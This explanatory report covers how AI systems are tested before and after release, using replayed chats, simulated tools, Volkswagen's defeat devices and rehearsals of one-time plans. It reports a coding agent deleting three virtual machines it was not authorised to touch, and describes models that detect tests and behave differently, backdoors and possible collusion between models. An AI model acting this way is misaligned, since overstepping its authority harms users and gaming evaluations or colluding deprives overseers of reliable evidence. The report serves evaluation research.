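Outside researchers can't run this check with OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. For ordinary chat, the forecasts were rougher but still useful. For six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations,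 and a model that is only chatting has few chances to lie about tools.

### Imitating the tools in a coding agent's work

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because one job can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change something. The researchers couldn't restore every outside system to its earlier state. They also didn't want to connect an unreleased model to live systems, where it might cause the damage they were trying to forecast. Instead, they used another language model as a *tool simulator* to imitate the real tools' replies.

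They tried this on about 120,000 recorded jobs that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The tool simulator could draw on four kinds of help:

- **The log of the original job.** If the new model asks for the same thing as the old one, it gets the same reply, including any temporary failure.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run a command on a copy and return the real result, as long as the command doesn't need the network.
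- **A store of earlier requests and replies.** It shows what a particular tool's answers usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated ending to the same job and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, about the rate expected from guessing.

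That score shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so they might share blind spots. A reply can also look real and be wrong. If a simulated search reports 212 matching files when there were 221, nothing about the reply looks fake, but the agent may act on the wrong number.

The original log is also least helpful when the new model does something the old one didn't, which is often what testers most want to see. For example, if the old agent never tried to delete a backup, the log doesn't contain the storage service's reply. In a second, more direct check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's jobs through GPT-5.4, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real jobs.

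OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports the method's results for a later release. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent and a newer judge, the simulated version won 42% of the comparisons. That could reflect a sharper judge, a model that works differently from the one in the logs, or both. OpenAI also says it couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation. The method's main advantage over older tests is that its forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so OpenAI will have to keep an old version of the simulation running if it wants to make those checks.

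One forecast was accurate. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its staff began using the model, although such actions remained rare. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, and later acknowledged that this might have destroyed someone's unsaved work. OpenAI released the model and advised users to supervise it on long coding jobs.

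## Systems that recognise a test

A forecast such as OpenAI's, like every stage so far, relies on the thing under test behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. The altitude-hold program normally does, because it gives the same command for the same readings on a bench or above a garden. But if a programmer added a line that selected a gentler gain whenever the program was running on the bench, the 473 bench flights in the company's promotion rule would be no evidence of how the drone flies outdoors.

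### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them through Californian cities, along motorways and up and down a mountain road. They focused mainly on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks.

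The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the limit for Volkswagen's Jetta diesel as 0.07 grams a mile, about 0.043 grams a kilometre. All three cars had to meet the same standard.

| Car | Laboratory result (grams per km) | Road results, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| C | Not tested | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain route |

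In the laboratory, car A emitted about half the limit. On the road it emitted 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory. The researchers didn't name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that A and B were Volkswagens.

These figures alone didn't prove cheating, since hills and traffic can raise emissions even in a car that isn't built to cheat. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, yet stayed within it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Cold starts, which usually raise emissions, couldn't explain the high road results, because the road tests began with warm engines while the laboratory test includes a cold start. Scans of the cars' computers also found no faults.

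The study prompted EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, that the cars contained a *defeat device*, software that detected when the car was being officially tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

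The first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the final number as about 590,000, including models with larger engines. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software. The road study did so with just three cars because the difference in emissions was so large. If the software had raised emissions by only 20%, hills and traffic could easily have hidden the increase.

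### The comparison with malware

Security analysts have long dealt with malware that behaves differently when it is being tested. They run a suspicious program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't do any damage, and watch what it does. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and, if it finds them, crashes, stalls or imitates a harmless program instead of attacking as it would on a victim's computer.

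Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evasive Intelligence* that tests of AI agents could fail in the same way. An agent works over many steps and can inspect its surroundings with its tools. Developers also tend to release agents that appear safe in tests, which could favour agents that behave well only when tested. Training or badly chosen incentives could produce this pattern even if the agent has no secret goal.

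They claim only that this is possible, and say that agents are not inherently malicious. Their evidence comes from controlled experiments. In one, researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. This shows that a model can carry such a condition, but not how often one would develop without someone deliberately adding it, as people did in the Volkswagen case.

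Aonzo and colleagues advise testers to run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. Testers should also run agents in realistic settings with irreversible actions blocked, treat an agent's attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign, and repeat their checks at unpredictable times after deployment.

Suppose the delivery company tests its complaints agent in four environments, with 200 cases in each, and the agent pays wrong refunds in 1%, 1%, 2% and 9% of cases. The average of 3.25% would hide that something about the fourth environment affects the agent. But the highest of several noisy results is usually too high. If the true rate were 2% everywhere, the highest of the four measured rates would average about 3%. The company should therefore rerun the worst environment with new cases before using its figure as an estimate.

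The company could also have staff grade a random 1% of the agent's finished conversations each week. Since nobody picks a conversation until it is over, nothing in it can mark it as a test.

### How often a model can tell

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2, partly to find out whether Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations through a new model, looks more like real use than older tests do. They showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 the full record of each conversation and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for unwanted behaviour) and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody is overseeing or grading it.

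| Source of the conversations | Classed as an evaluation when asked | Stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
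| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

On all the older tests, the copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the records as evaluations. The mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Almost all of the 26.80% in the table comes from one test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs. The model mentioned being tested in about 44% of that test's runs. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

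The similar results from simulated and real conversations are unsurprising, since the simulation uses real people's messages. They are still useful, because a replay could have introduced its own signs of a test. However, they cover only ChatGPT conversations, and an agent that uses many tools would have more chances to notice something odd. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for the previous model.

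Other models seem to mention tests more often. A forum review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, gives a rate of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, against 1–3% for earlier models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 an evaluation-awareness score of 60%. Because the tests and definitions differ, these figures don't show which model is most aware.

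### From recognition to behaviour

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and even if it does mention the test, it may not act any differently. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME problem as a test, but it probably solves an equation the same way whether the equation comes from a benchmark or a student.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal representations of six openly available models with what the models write. Using 16 pairs of prompts, they found a pattern in each model's internal activity that depended on whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The pattern also distinguished real conversations from benchmark questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model (0.5 is chance). This accuracy is moderate, and some of it may reflect differences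 in writing style between chats and benchmarks.

The models rarely say that they recognise a test. A grading model found hints of this awareness in 0.17% to 6.1% of each model's answers, and nearly all of those hints were weak or ambiguous. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would contain a hint. A tester who counts such remarks may therefore miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

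Recognition distorts a test only if it also changes behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 80% otherwise. If it recognises 40% of the test prompts, the measured refusal rate is 86%, which is 6 points too high (0.4 × 15). If it recognises only 2%, the error is 0.3 points.

Several studies suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes work by the company Goodfire and AISI that found that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks to more refusals. This correlation can mislead, because a crudely dangerous request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse,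 so the model might have refused it anyway.

Experiments that change the model's internal activity avoid much of that problem because the prompts stay the same. A talk from November 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one such experiment from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence that awareness had been improving the model's behaviour. But suppressing a feature can also affect other parts of the model's reasoning, so some of the misbehaviour may have had another cause.

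A model's behaviour also depends on what kind of test it takes a request to be. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined how often Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety benchmark. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model's reasoning treated the request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. A model that thinks it is being tested can therefore look less safe than it is, as well as safer. The Claude models that attacked real companies while assuming they were part of an exercise are an extreme example.

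The error can go either way, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

Searching a model's reasoning for such remarks offers only limited protection. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found almost none in most of the open models it tested on scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaving. Monitoring what a model writes can't show whether it took the scenarios as real or recognised them as tests without saying so.

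### The stages that suffer most and least

AI models are most likely to recognise tests that use invented scenarios and imitated tools. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of the older tests, and the tests for scheming and reward hacking produced the most reasoning about evaluation. Copying the real software should help, but perhaps less than testers hope. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. An exact copy of the delivery company's database won't help much if the customer in the test asks for something no real customer would.

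A system is much less likely to recognise a test in replayed conversations or shadow mode because the inputs come from real use. An agent in shadow mode may still notice that its refunds never arrive, so this protection is strongest for a single response and weakens over a long task. In a limited live trial the inputs and consequences are both real, but an agent might behave more carefully if its instructions mention the trial. The company can avoid that by leaving the trial out of the instructions and enforcing the limits through the agent's permissions. Random checks on finished work in full operation should be the least likely to be recognised.

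Dangerous situations seldom arise in the stages that are harder to recognise as tests. A company can't wait for a real customer to ask for help with a weapon before finding out how its model responds, so it still needs invented tests for such requests. A failure in one is worth investigating even if the model recognised it as a test. A pass is weaker evidence, particularly for estimating how often the model will misbehave in use.

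Conventional control programs are easier to check, since engineers can read the code and look for any line that behaves differently on the bench. Regulators usually have less access to a manufacturer's code. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using defeat devices, EPA announced that it would add screening for them to its checks on new and existing cars.

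## Testing a plan that will be carried out once

A plan written out in advance stays the same when it is tested. If an AI system writes out twelve database commands and an ordinary program runs them in order, the rehearsal and the live run use the same commands. A reviewer can also read the commands beforehand and look for any that treat a test machine differently, which isn't possible with an AI agent that chooses each action as it goes. But the earlier stages built up evidence through repetition, and the written plan will be carried out only once.

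### The case against

A single clean rehearsal is very weak statistical evidence. By the formula behind the rule of three, it rules out only failure rates above 95%, since a plan that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5% chance of passing. Two clean rehearsals lower the limit to 78%, but only if they are independent, and repeated runs on the same copy of a database mostly give the same result.

Shadow mode cannot test such a plan either, because it compares a new system with one already doing the same job. A new altitude-hold program can run beside the old one, and their outputs can be compared, but a plan for moving a database has no older plan in operation to compare it with.

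The world also changes between rehearsal and execution. Suppose a company's developers alter the structure of its customer database about once every ten days. If the team rehearses on Friday and acts on Sunday, there is an 18% chance that the structure has changed in between. With an hour's gap, the chance is 0.4%.

Rehearsals also lead to changes in the plan. If a team corrects each fault it finds and stops at the first clean run, the version it carries out will have passed only one rehearsal, however many came before.

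A rehearsal may also fail to show how the people affected will react. Employees who play the customers know that nothing depends on their answers. A company that rehearses its reply to a ransom demand can't know how the criminals will respond, and they may base their next demand on that reply.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, made a much broader version of this objection in 2022. He argued that people will have to align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because they can only run safe tests on systems too weak to do the damage. The point applies to most rehearsals. A rehearsal is safe because it leaves out something that the real event includes, and the fault may lie in the part left out.

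### The case for

A test pilot can explore an aircraft's limits flight by flight, but a space crew commits itself to the whole mission at lift-off. For this reason, Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973) concluded in *Apollo Experience Report* that space flight generally depends more on simulation than aircraft testing does, and that its simulators need the highest fidelity. The crews who landed on the Moon spent slightly more than half of their training time in simulators.

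Each mission happened once, but NASA kept the simulators and improved them. The simulators for Mercury, its first crewed programme, did not adequately reproduce the view out of the window. The flights showed how much that view mattered, and NASA set out to correct the problem for the next programme. Early training also exposed astronauts to heat, noise and tumbling, but the flights showed no harm to their performance on missions of up to 22 hours, so later training paid less attention to such conditions.

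Engineers can use evidence from other cases to judge an AI plan in the same way. The sequence of commands may be new, but the tool that copies a database has probably copied thousands of others. Engineers can also have the planner write hundreds of similar plans and count how many contain a serious mistake. In this report's terms, the planner is a controller, even though each plan is not. This evidence is weaker if the test plans are not similar enough to the real one. A planner that has moved 300 small databases without trouble may still fail on a very large one.

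One rehearsal can also reveal a lot if the likely faults are built into the plan. A command that names a missing table, for example, fails every time. Suppose experience suggests a 30% chance that a new plan contains a fault of this kind, and a rehearsal would expose 90% of them. After one clean rehearsal, the chance that such a fault remains is about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If the rehearsal environment is poorer and would expose only half, the chance is about 18%.

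This is consistent with the 95% limit, which assumes that nothing is known beforehand. But it means that the value of a rehearsal depends on two estimates that the team has to justify. The faults in the first Ariane 5 and in Starliner's clock were both built in, and a single realistic run would have exposed either.

Separating the planner from whatever carries out the plan makes such a rehearsal possible. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argued in a 2019 report that powerful AI does not have to be a single agent that both plans and acts. Some systems could propose plans and others criticise them, while people choose between them. This gives testers a finished plan that they can compare with alternatives, try on a copy and reject before it is carried out.

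The critics might share the planner's mistakes or even collude with it. Drexler thought people could avoid collusion, for example by using systems that differ in design and training and limiting communication between them. These measures also seem sensible against honest mistakes, though two models trained on much the same text may misread a manual in the same way. A plan fixed in advance also can't respond to anything its author didn't foresee.

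### Two drives on Mars

Nobody can interrupt the Perseverance rover's plans in time, because a signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to reach it. Its drivers therefore lay out a line of *waypoints*, places where the rover takes up new instructions, then send the route and see the result later. An AI model laid out the waypoints for the first time on 8 and 10 December 2025. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover for NASA.

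The second drive took two and a half hours. At that pace, the rover covers about 65 metres in the 40 minutes it would take to send a warning to Earth and receive a reply, so the route had to be good before it was sent to the rover.

Claude was the planner. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. Claude then studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its work. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL adds that the AI also used data on the slope of the ground.

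Three other safeguards stood between Claude's draft and the rover's wheels.

| Safeguard | What it contributed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| JPL's simulation | Checked the commands and the rover's predicted positions, using more than 500,000 variables | Anything missing from its model of the ground |
| Rover drivers | Set the opening stretch on 10 December, and divided the route more finely near sand ripples | Ground that the rover's cameras had not yet seen clearly |
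| The rover's own navigation | Chose the exact path between waypoints during the drive | Soft sand that looks level |

JPL describes the simulation as a check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it also predicted hazards along the route. Neither says what terrain data the simulation used. If it used the same orbital images that Claude used to plan the route, it could not have detected hazards those images didn't show, even by checking 500,000 variables. Each pixel in even the sharpest of those images covers about 25 to 30 centimetres.

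JPL and Anthropic also disagree about what the drivers contributed. JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the pictures from the rover's own cameras, which showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* fits Anthropic's account better, because it shows that the drivers used the rover's pictures to set the first part of the second drive. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can therefore only describe the draft.

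Anthropic calls the drivers' changes minor. They were probably short, but they concerned sand, a serious hazard for a rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Perseverance's navigation software may help less with sand because it maps the shape of the ground. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that planning by shape alone does not fully capture how much the wheels may slip. The drivers therefore corrected the plan in a place where both the orbital images and the rover's software were limited.

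Everywhere else, the rover's software had a large role in choosing the path. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing several paths from moment to moment. It could choose only within marked areas that NASA calls "keep-in zones", which work like the limits in a live trial. The rover normally travels this way. Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* reports that the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, has handled 90% of the distance so far, between waypoints chosen by people.

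Two successful drives therefore provide little evidence about Claude's planning. With so many safeguards, a mediocre route might have succeeded too, and nobody drove a human planner's route over the same ground for comparison. Even if both successes were due entirely to Claude's planning, they would rule out only failure rates above 78%. The drives are much better evidence that the whole arrangement works, partly because only the planner was new. JPL uses the simulation every day, and each ordinary drive lets its engineers compare another prediction with the result.

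Engineers could test the planner on past drives. *Learning to Drive on Mars* assembled records from about 500 Martian days, covering 45 kilometres, with images, positions and estimates of slip. Claude could plan some of those drives using what was known before each one, and engineers could compare its routes with what the rover found. They would have to leave those drives out of the model's background material. They should also count each route that a driver had to correct as a partial failure, for the same reason that a drone company should log every takeover by its backup program.

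This test would share a weakness with shadow mode. If Claude's route crossed ground that the rover had not, the records might show rocks there but not whether the wheels would have sunk.

One way to cope with changing conditions is to leave part of the planning until the last moment. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software on the rover that makes scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy. The exact schedule doesn't exist in advance, so engineers can't rehearse it. They have to test the scheduler on many hypothetical days instead, as they would test a controller.

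### Apollo 13

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, on its way to the Moon. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module and switched off the command module to save its batteries. Only the command module had a heat shield, so they would have to start it again, cold and on battery power, before they reached the Earth's atmosphere. Universe Today's *Even More Things That Saved Apollo 13* says that nobody had done this before, and that engineers wrote the procedure in three days, a job that usually took months.

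NASA's report on Apollo 13 says that the team trained for re-entry left the normal shift rota and spent two days on the new timeline and procedures. The same people then ran that phase of the flight, so the controllers knew the reason for every step. The checking was more independent. Ken Mattingly, an astronaut removed from the crew days before launch after exposure to German measles, helped to test the procedures in simulators.

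The lunar module and the command module each had a checklist, and the two could conflict even if each was sound on its own. *Thirteen*, a book about the Apollo 13 flight, describes a final run in linked simulators to confirm that the checklists worked together. Mattingly ran it, and it was expected to take at least four more hours.

Mattingly read the command module's procedure to the crew by radio. In the transcript published by Spacelog, he says the team had run it several times, in Houston and at the launch site in Florida, and that another run was under way as he spoke. He told Jack Swigert, who would operate the command module, that the timing was comfortable except while Swigert aligned the navigation platform and the crew closed up the lunar module. He also warned Swigert not to begin the main power-up more than two and a half hours before re-entry, because the batteries might run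 short.

Some of the corrections Mattingly read out concerned mismatches with the normal checklist. One step put the thruster controls into a mode that needed electronics the crew would leave off, so he gave Swigert a different setting. The transcript doesn't show whether the team found this in a simulator or on paper, but a rehearsal would expose it on the first attempt.

The simulators couldn't reproduce every flight condition. When the ground team tested a slow roll of the spacecraft, Charlie Duke told the crew that the simulator had "no slosh", according to another Spacelog transcript. In flight, liquid moving in the tanks can disturb a roll. In a conversation annotated in *Day 6, part 2* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2020), Swigert estimates the command module's temperature at about 45 degrees Fahrenheit (7°C) and says that water coats its windows. The crew also reported that their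 drinking water tank was empty. Engineers later found plenty of water in it, so the tank or its pipes had probably frozen.

Sunlit debris and escaping gas around the spacecraft made it hard to recognise the stars that astronauts normally used to align the navigation platform, so the crew used the Sun, the Moon and the Earth instead. No amount of rehearsing the normal method would have helped them.

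Testing took time that the crew needed. Woods and colleagues' transcript shows that Mission Control offered to read the crew the first part of the procedure 125 hours and 26 minutes into the flight, but Mattingly did not begin until 48 minutes later. During the wait Jim Lovell, the commander, complained that the crew had to receive the procedures, study them and still get some sleep. A rougher plan may be better than an improved one that arrives too late for its users to understand.

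Mattingly also deliberately left an angle out of the procedure because the figure in the old checklist was wrong, and he promised the right one by morning. The crew were used to this, because NASA radioed up many late figures using standard forms, called PADs, whose layout the astronauts already knew. The team could rehearse the sequence thoroughly and later fill in the numbers that depended on the spacecraft's latest position.

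The power-up worked, and the crew landed safely on 17 April. One success can't show how likely success was, or how many of the rehearsals were necessary. The simulators were probably most useful for checking the order of the switches, the timing and the electrical load, which they could reproduce well. The simulators had also been used far more than the plan had. Crews had spent about 25,000 hours in the simulators for the two craft by Apollo 15, according to Woodling and colleagues, though some of those hours came after Apollo 13.

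### Moving a customer database in twelve steps

Suppose the delivery company asks an AI system for a plan to move its customer database to a new server. The plan has twelve steps, and three of them cannot be undone.

| Step in the AI's plan | Can the company undo it? | Place in a safer order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | Yes | 1 |
| 2. Set up the new server | Yes | 2 |
| 3. Create the new tables | Yes | 3 |
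| 4. Email 40,000 customers a new login address | No | 10 |
| 5. Copy the records | Yes | 4 |
| 6. Convert the copies to a new format | Yes | 5 |
| 7. Compare the copies with the originals | Yes | 6 |
| 8. Destroy the key that decrypts the old records | No | 11 |
| 9. Pause bookings | Yes | 7 |
| 10. Copy the records that have changed since step 5 | Yes | 8 |
| 11. Connect the booking service to the new database and reopen it | Yes, for a while | 9 |
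| 12. Delete the old database and its backup | No | 12 |

If each of the 12 steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole plan works about 89% of the time (0.99^12). The consequences of a failure depend on which step fails. If setting up the new server fails, the company tries again the next night. If copying fails after the email has gone out, 40,000 customers have an address that doesn't work.

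In the AI's order, the fourth step is the first irreversible one, so 8.4% of attempts fail at or after a step that the company can't undo. The safer order puts the nine reversible steps first. In that order, 8.6% of attempts fail during the reversible steps, but the company can go back if it notices the failure. Only 2.7% fail in the last three steps. The plan still succeeds 89% of the time, but failures at or after an irreversible step fall by about two-thirds.

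**Reading the plan and running it on imitated tools** takes minutes and catches misspelt names and missing information. For example, step 10 needs the time at which step 5 began, which the plan never records. The imitated run might miss a worse fault. Step 8 destroys the key that step 10 needs to read the old records, but a language model imitating the database may return the records anyway. The 99% figure also leaves out this fault, because it is calculated as if the steps did not affect each other.

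Running the plan on a full copy of the database exposes the missing key, because a step that needs the key would fail on a real database. This works only if the team includes step 8, which destroys the key, and people are tempted to leave dangerous steps out of a rehearsal. The copy needs its own key, because destroying a shared one would make the company's live records unreadable.

The size of the test database also matters. Suppose the live database holds 600 gigabytes, and the tool in step 10 finds changed records by reading everything at 200 megabytes a second. That takes 50 minutes, during which nobody can book a delivery. On a 1% sample it would take 30 seconds, so the team would not notice the problem.

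**Running it with the booking service attached.** Like the two Apollo checklists, the new database and the booking service may each work alone but not together. If the database stores customer 00417 as the number 417, and the booking service searches for the text "00417", it won't find that customer.

After each correction the team should run the whole sequence again, which is easy on a copy. Comparing the old and new versions of the plan line by line also helps. An AI system asked to correct step 10 may also rewrite step 6 without mentioning it, and a reviewer who reads only the summary would miss the change. Changing one step leaves the evidence about earlier steps largely intact but weakens the evidence about every step that uses its result.

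**Shadow mode.** The migration happens only once, but the new database can be checked against the old one many times. After copying the data, the company can send each live query to both databases, answer customers from the old one and compare the results. If it handles 20,000 queries a day and 60 get different answers, engineers can trace those 60 back to a cause, such as a mistake in converting foreign phone numbers.

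In a limited live trial, the company can move 400 customers first. If 5% of them think the email is a scam and call, it gets 20 calls and rewrites the message. It would get 2,000 calls if it sent the same email to everyone at once. By the time the next 4,000 customers move, the company has carried out most of the plan once. The drawback is that it has to run two live databases side by side, so each program needs a way to find which one holds a customer's records.

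**The last three steps.** A pass on Friday doesn't show that a step is safe on Sunday, so each of these steps needs a check on the live system just before it:

- Before the email, a member of staff logs in through the new address from outside the company.
- Before it destroys the key, the company restores a backup of the *new* database on a spare machine, opens it, and confirms that no program has read the old one for a week.
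- Before the final deletion, somebody other than the plan's author approves it.

If these checks catch four out of five faults, the chance of failing in the last three steps falls from 2.7% to about 0.5%. The team should also compare the live database's structure with the rehearsed one before the first copy, and stop if they differ. A developer might have added a column for garden gate codes since the rehearsal, and a command that lists the rehearsed columns by name would not copy it.

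A week's wait costs little more than rent for the old server, but it makes step 11 harder to undo, because every booking made on the new database is missing from the old one. The company can keep the step reversible by writing each booking to both databases until it destroys the key.

Some plans can't leave every irreversible step until last. Apollo 13's crew had to discard the damaged service module and the lunar module before re-entry. They kept the lunar module, which was supplying power and air, until about an hour before they reached the atmosphere. Planners can make other steps reversible for a time. If the delivery company stores the old key in a sealed safe for a year, anyone who needs the old records can still recover them, although regulators may object to keeping customers' data that long.

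### Which parts of the method transfer

Testing on a copy transfers best to a one-time plan, because the faults it finds are usually in the plan itself. It works well for software, reasonably well for switches and electrical loads, and poorly for conditions like those in Swigert's cold, wet cabin. Isolation, automatic stop rules and limits on damage also transfer, and they matter more than usual because there is no second attempt.

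Counting clean runs is a way to test the planner, the tools and the simulator, but not a plan that will be carried out once. Before approving such a plan, a company can ask how many similar plans the same system has written, how many of them people had to correct, and how often the rehearsal environment has predicted what happened afterwards. If the system has written no similar plans and nobody knows how well the rehearsal environment predicts live results, one clean rehearsal should provide little reassurance.

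The company can use shadow mode and limited live trials for a one-time plan when it can divide the work into parts or build the new system beside the old. Many plans that look like single events allow this. After many rehearsals, asking the AI for a version that can be tested this way is often more useful than rehearsing again.

Staged testing is weakest when a plan depends on one irreversible act and on how people will respond to it, such as a public accusation or a hostile offer for a rival company. A rehearsal can confirm that the documents are correct and the phone lines work, but it cannot show how the rival will respond to an offer. The company has only its own judgement and the AI's to predict that, and the AI's fluency in describing a response is not evidence that the rival will behave that way.
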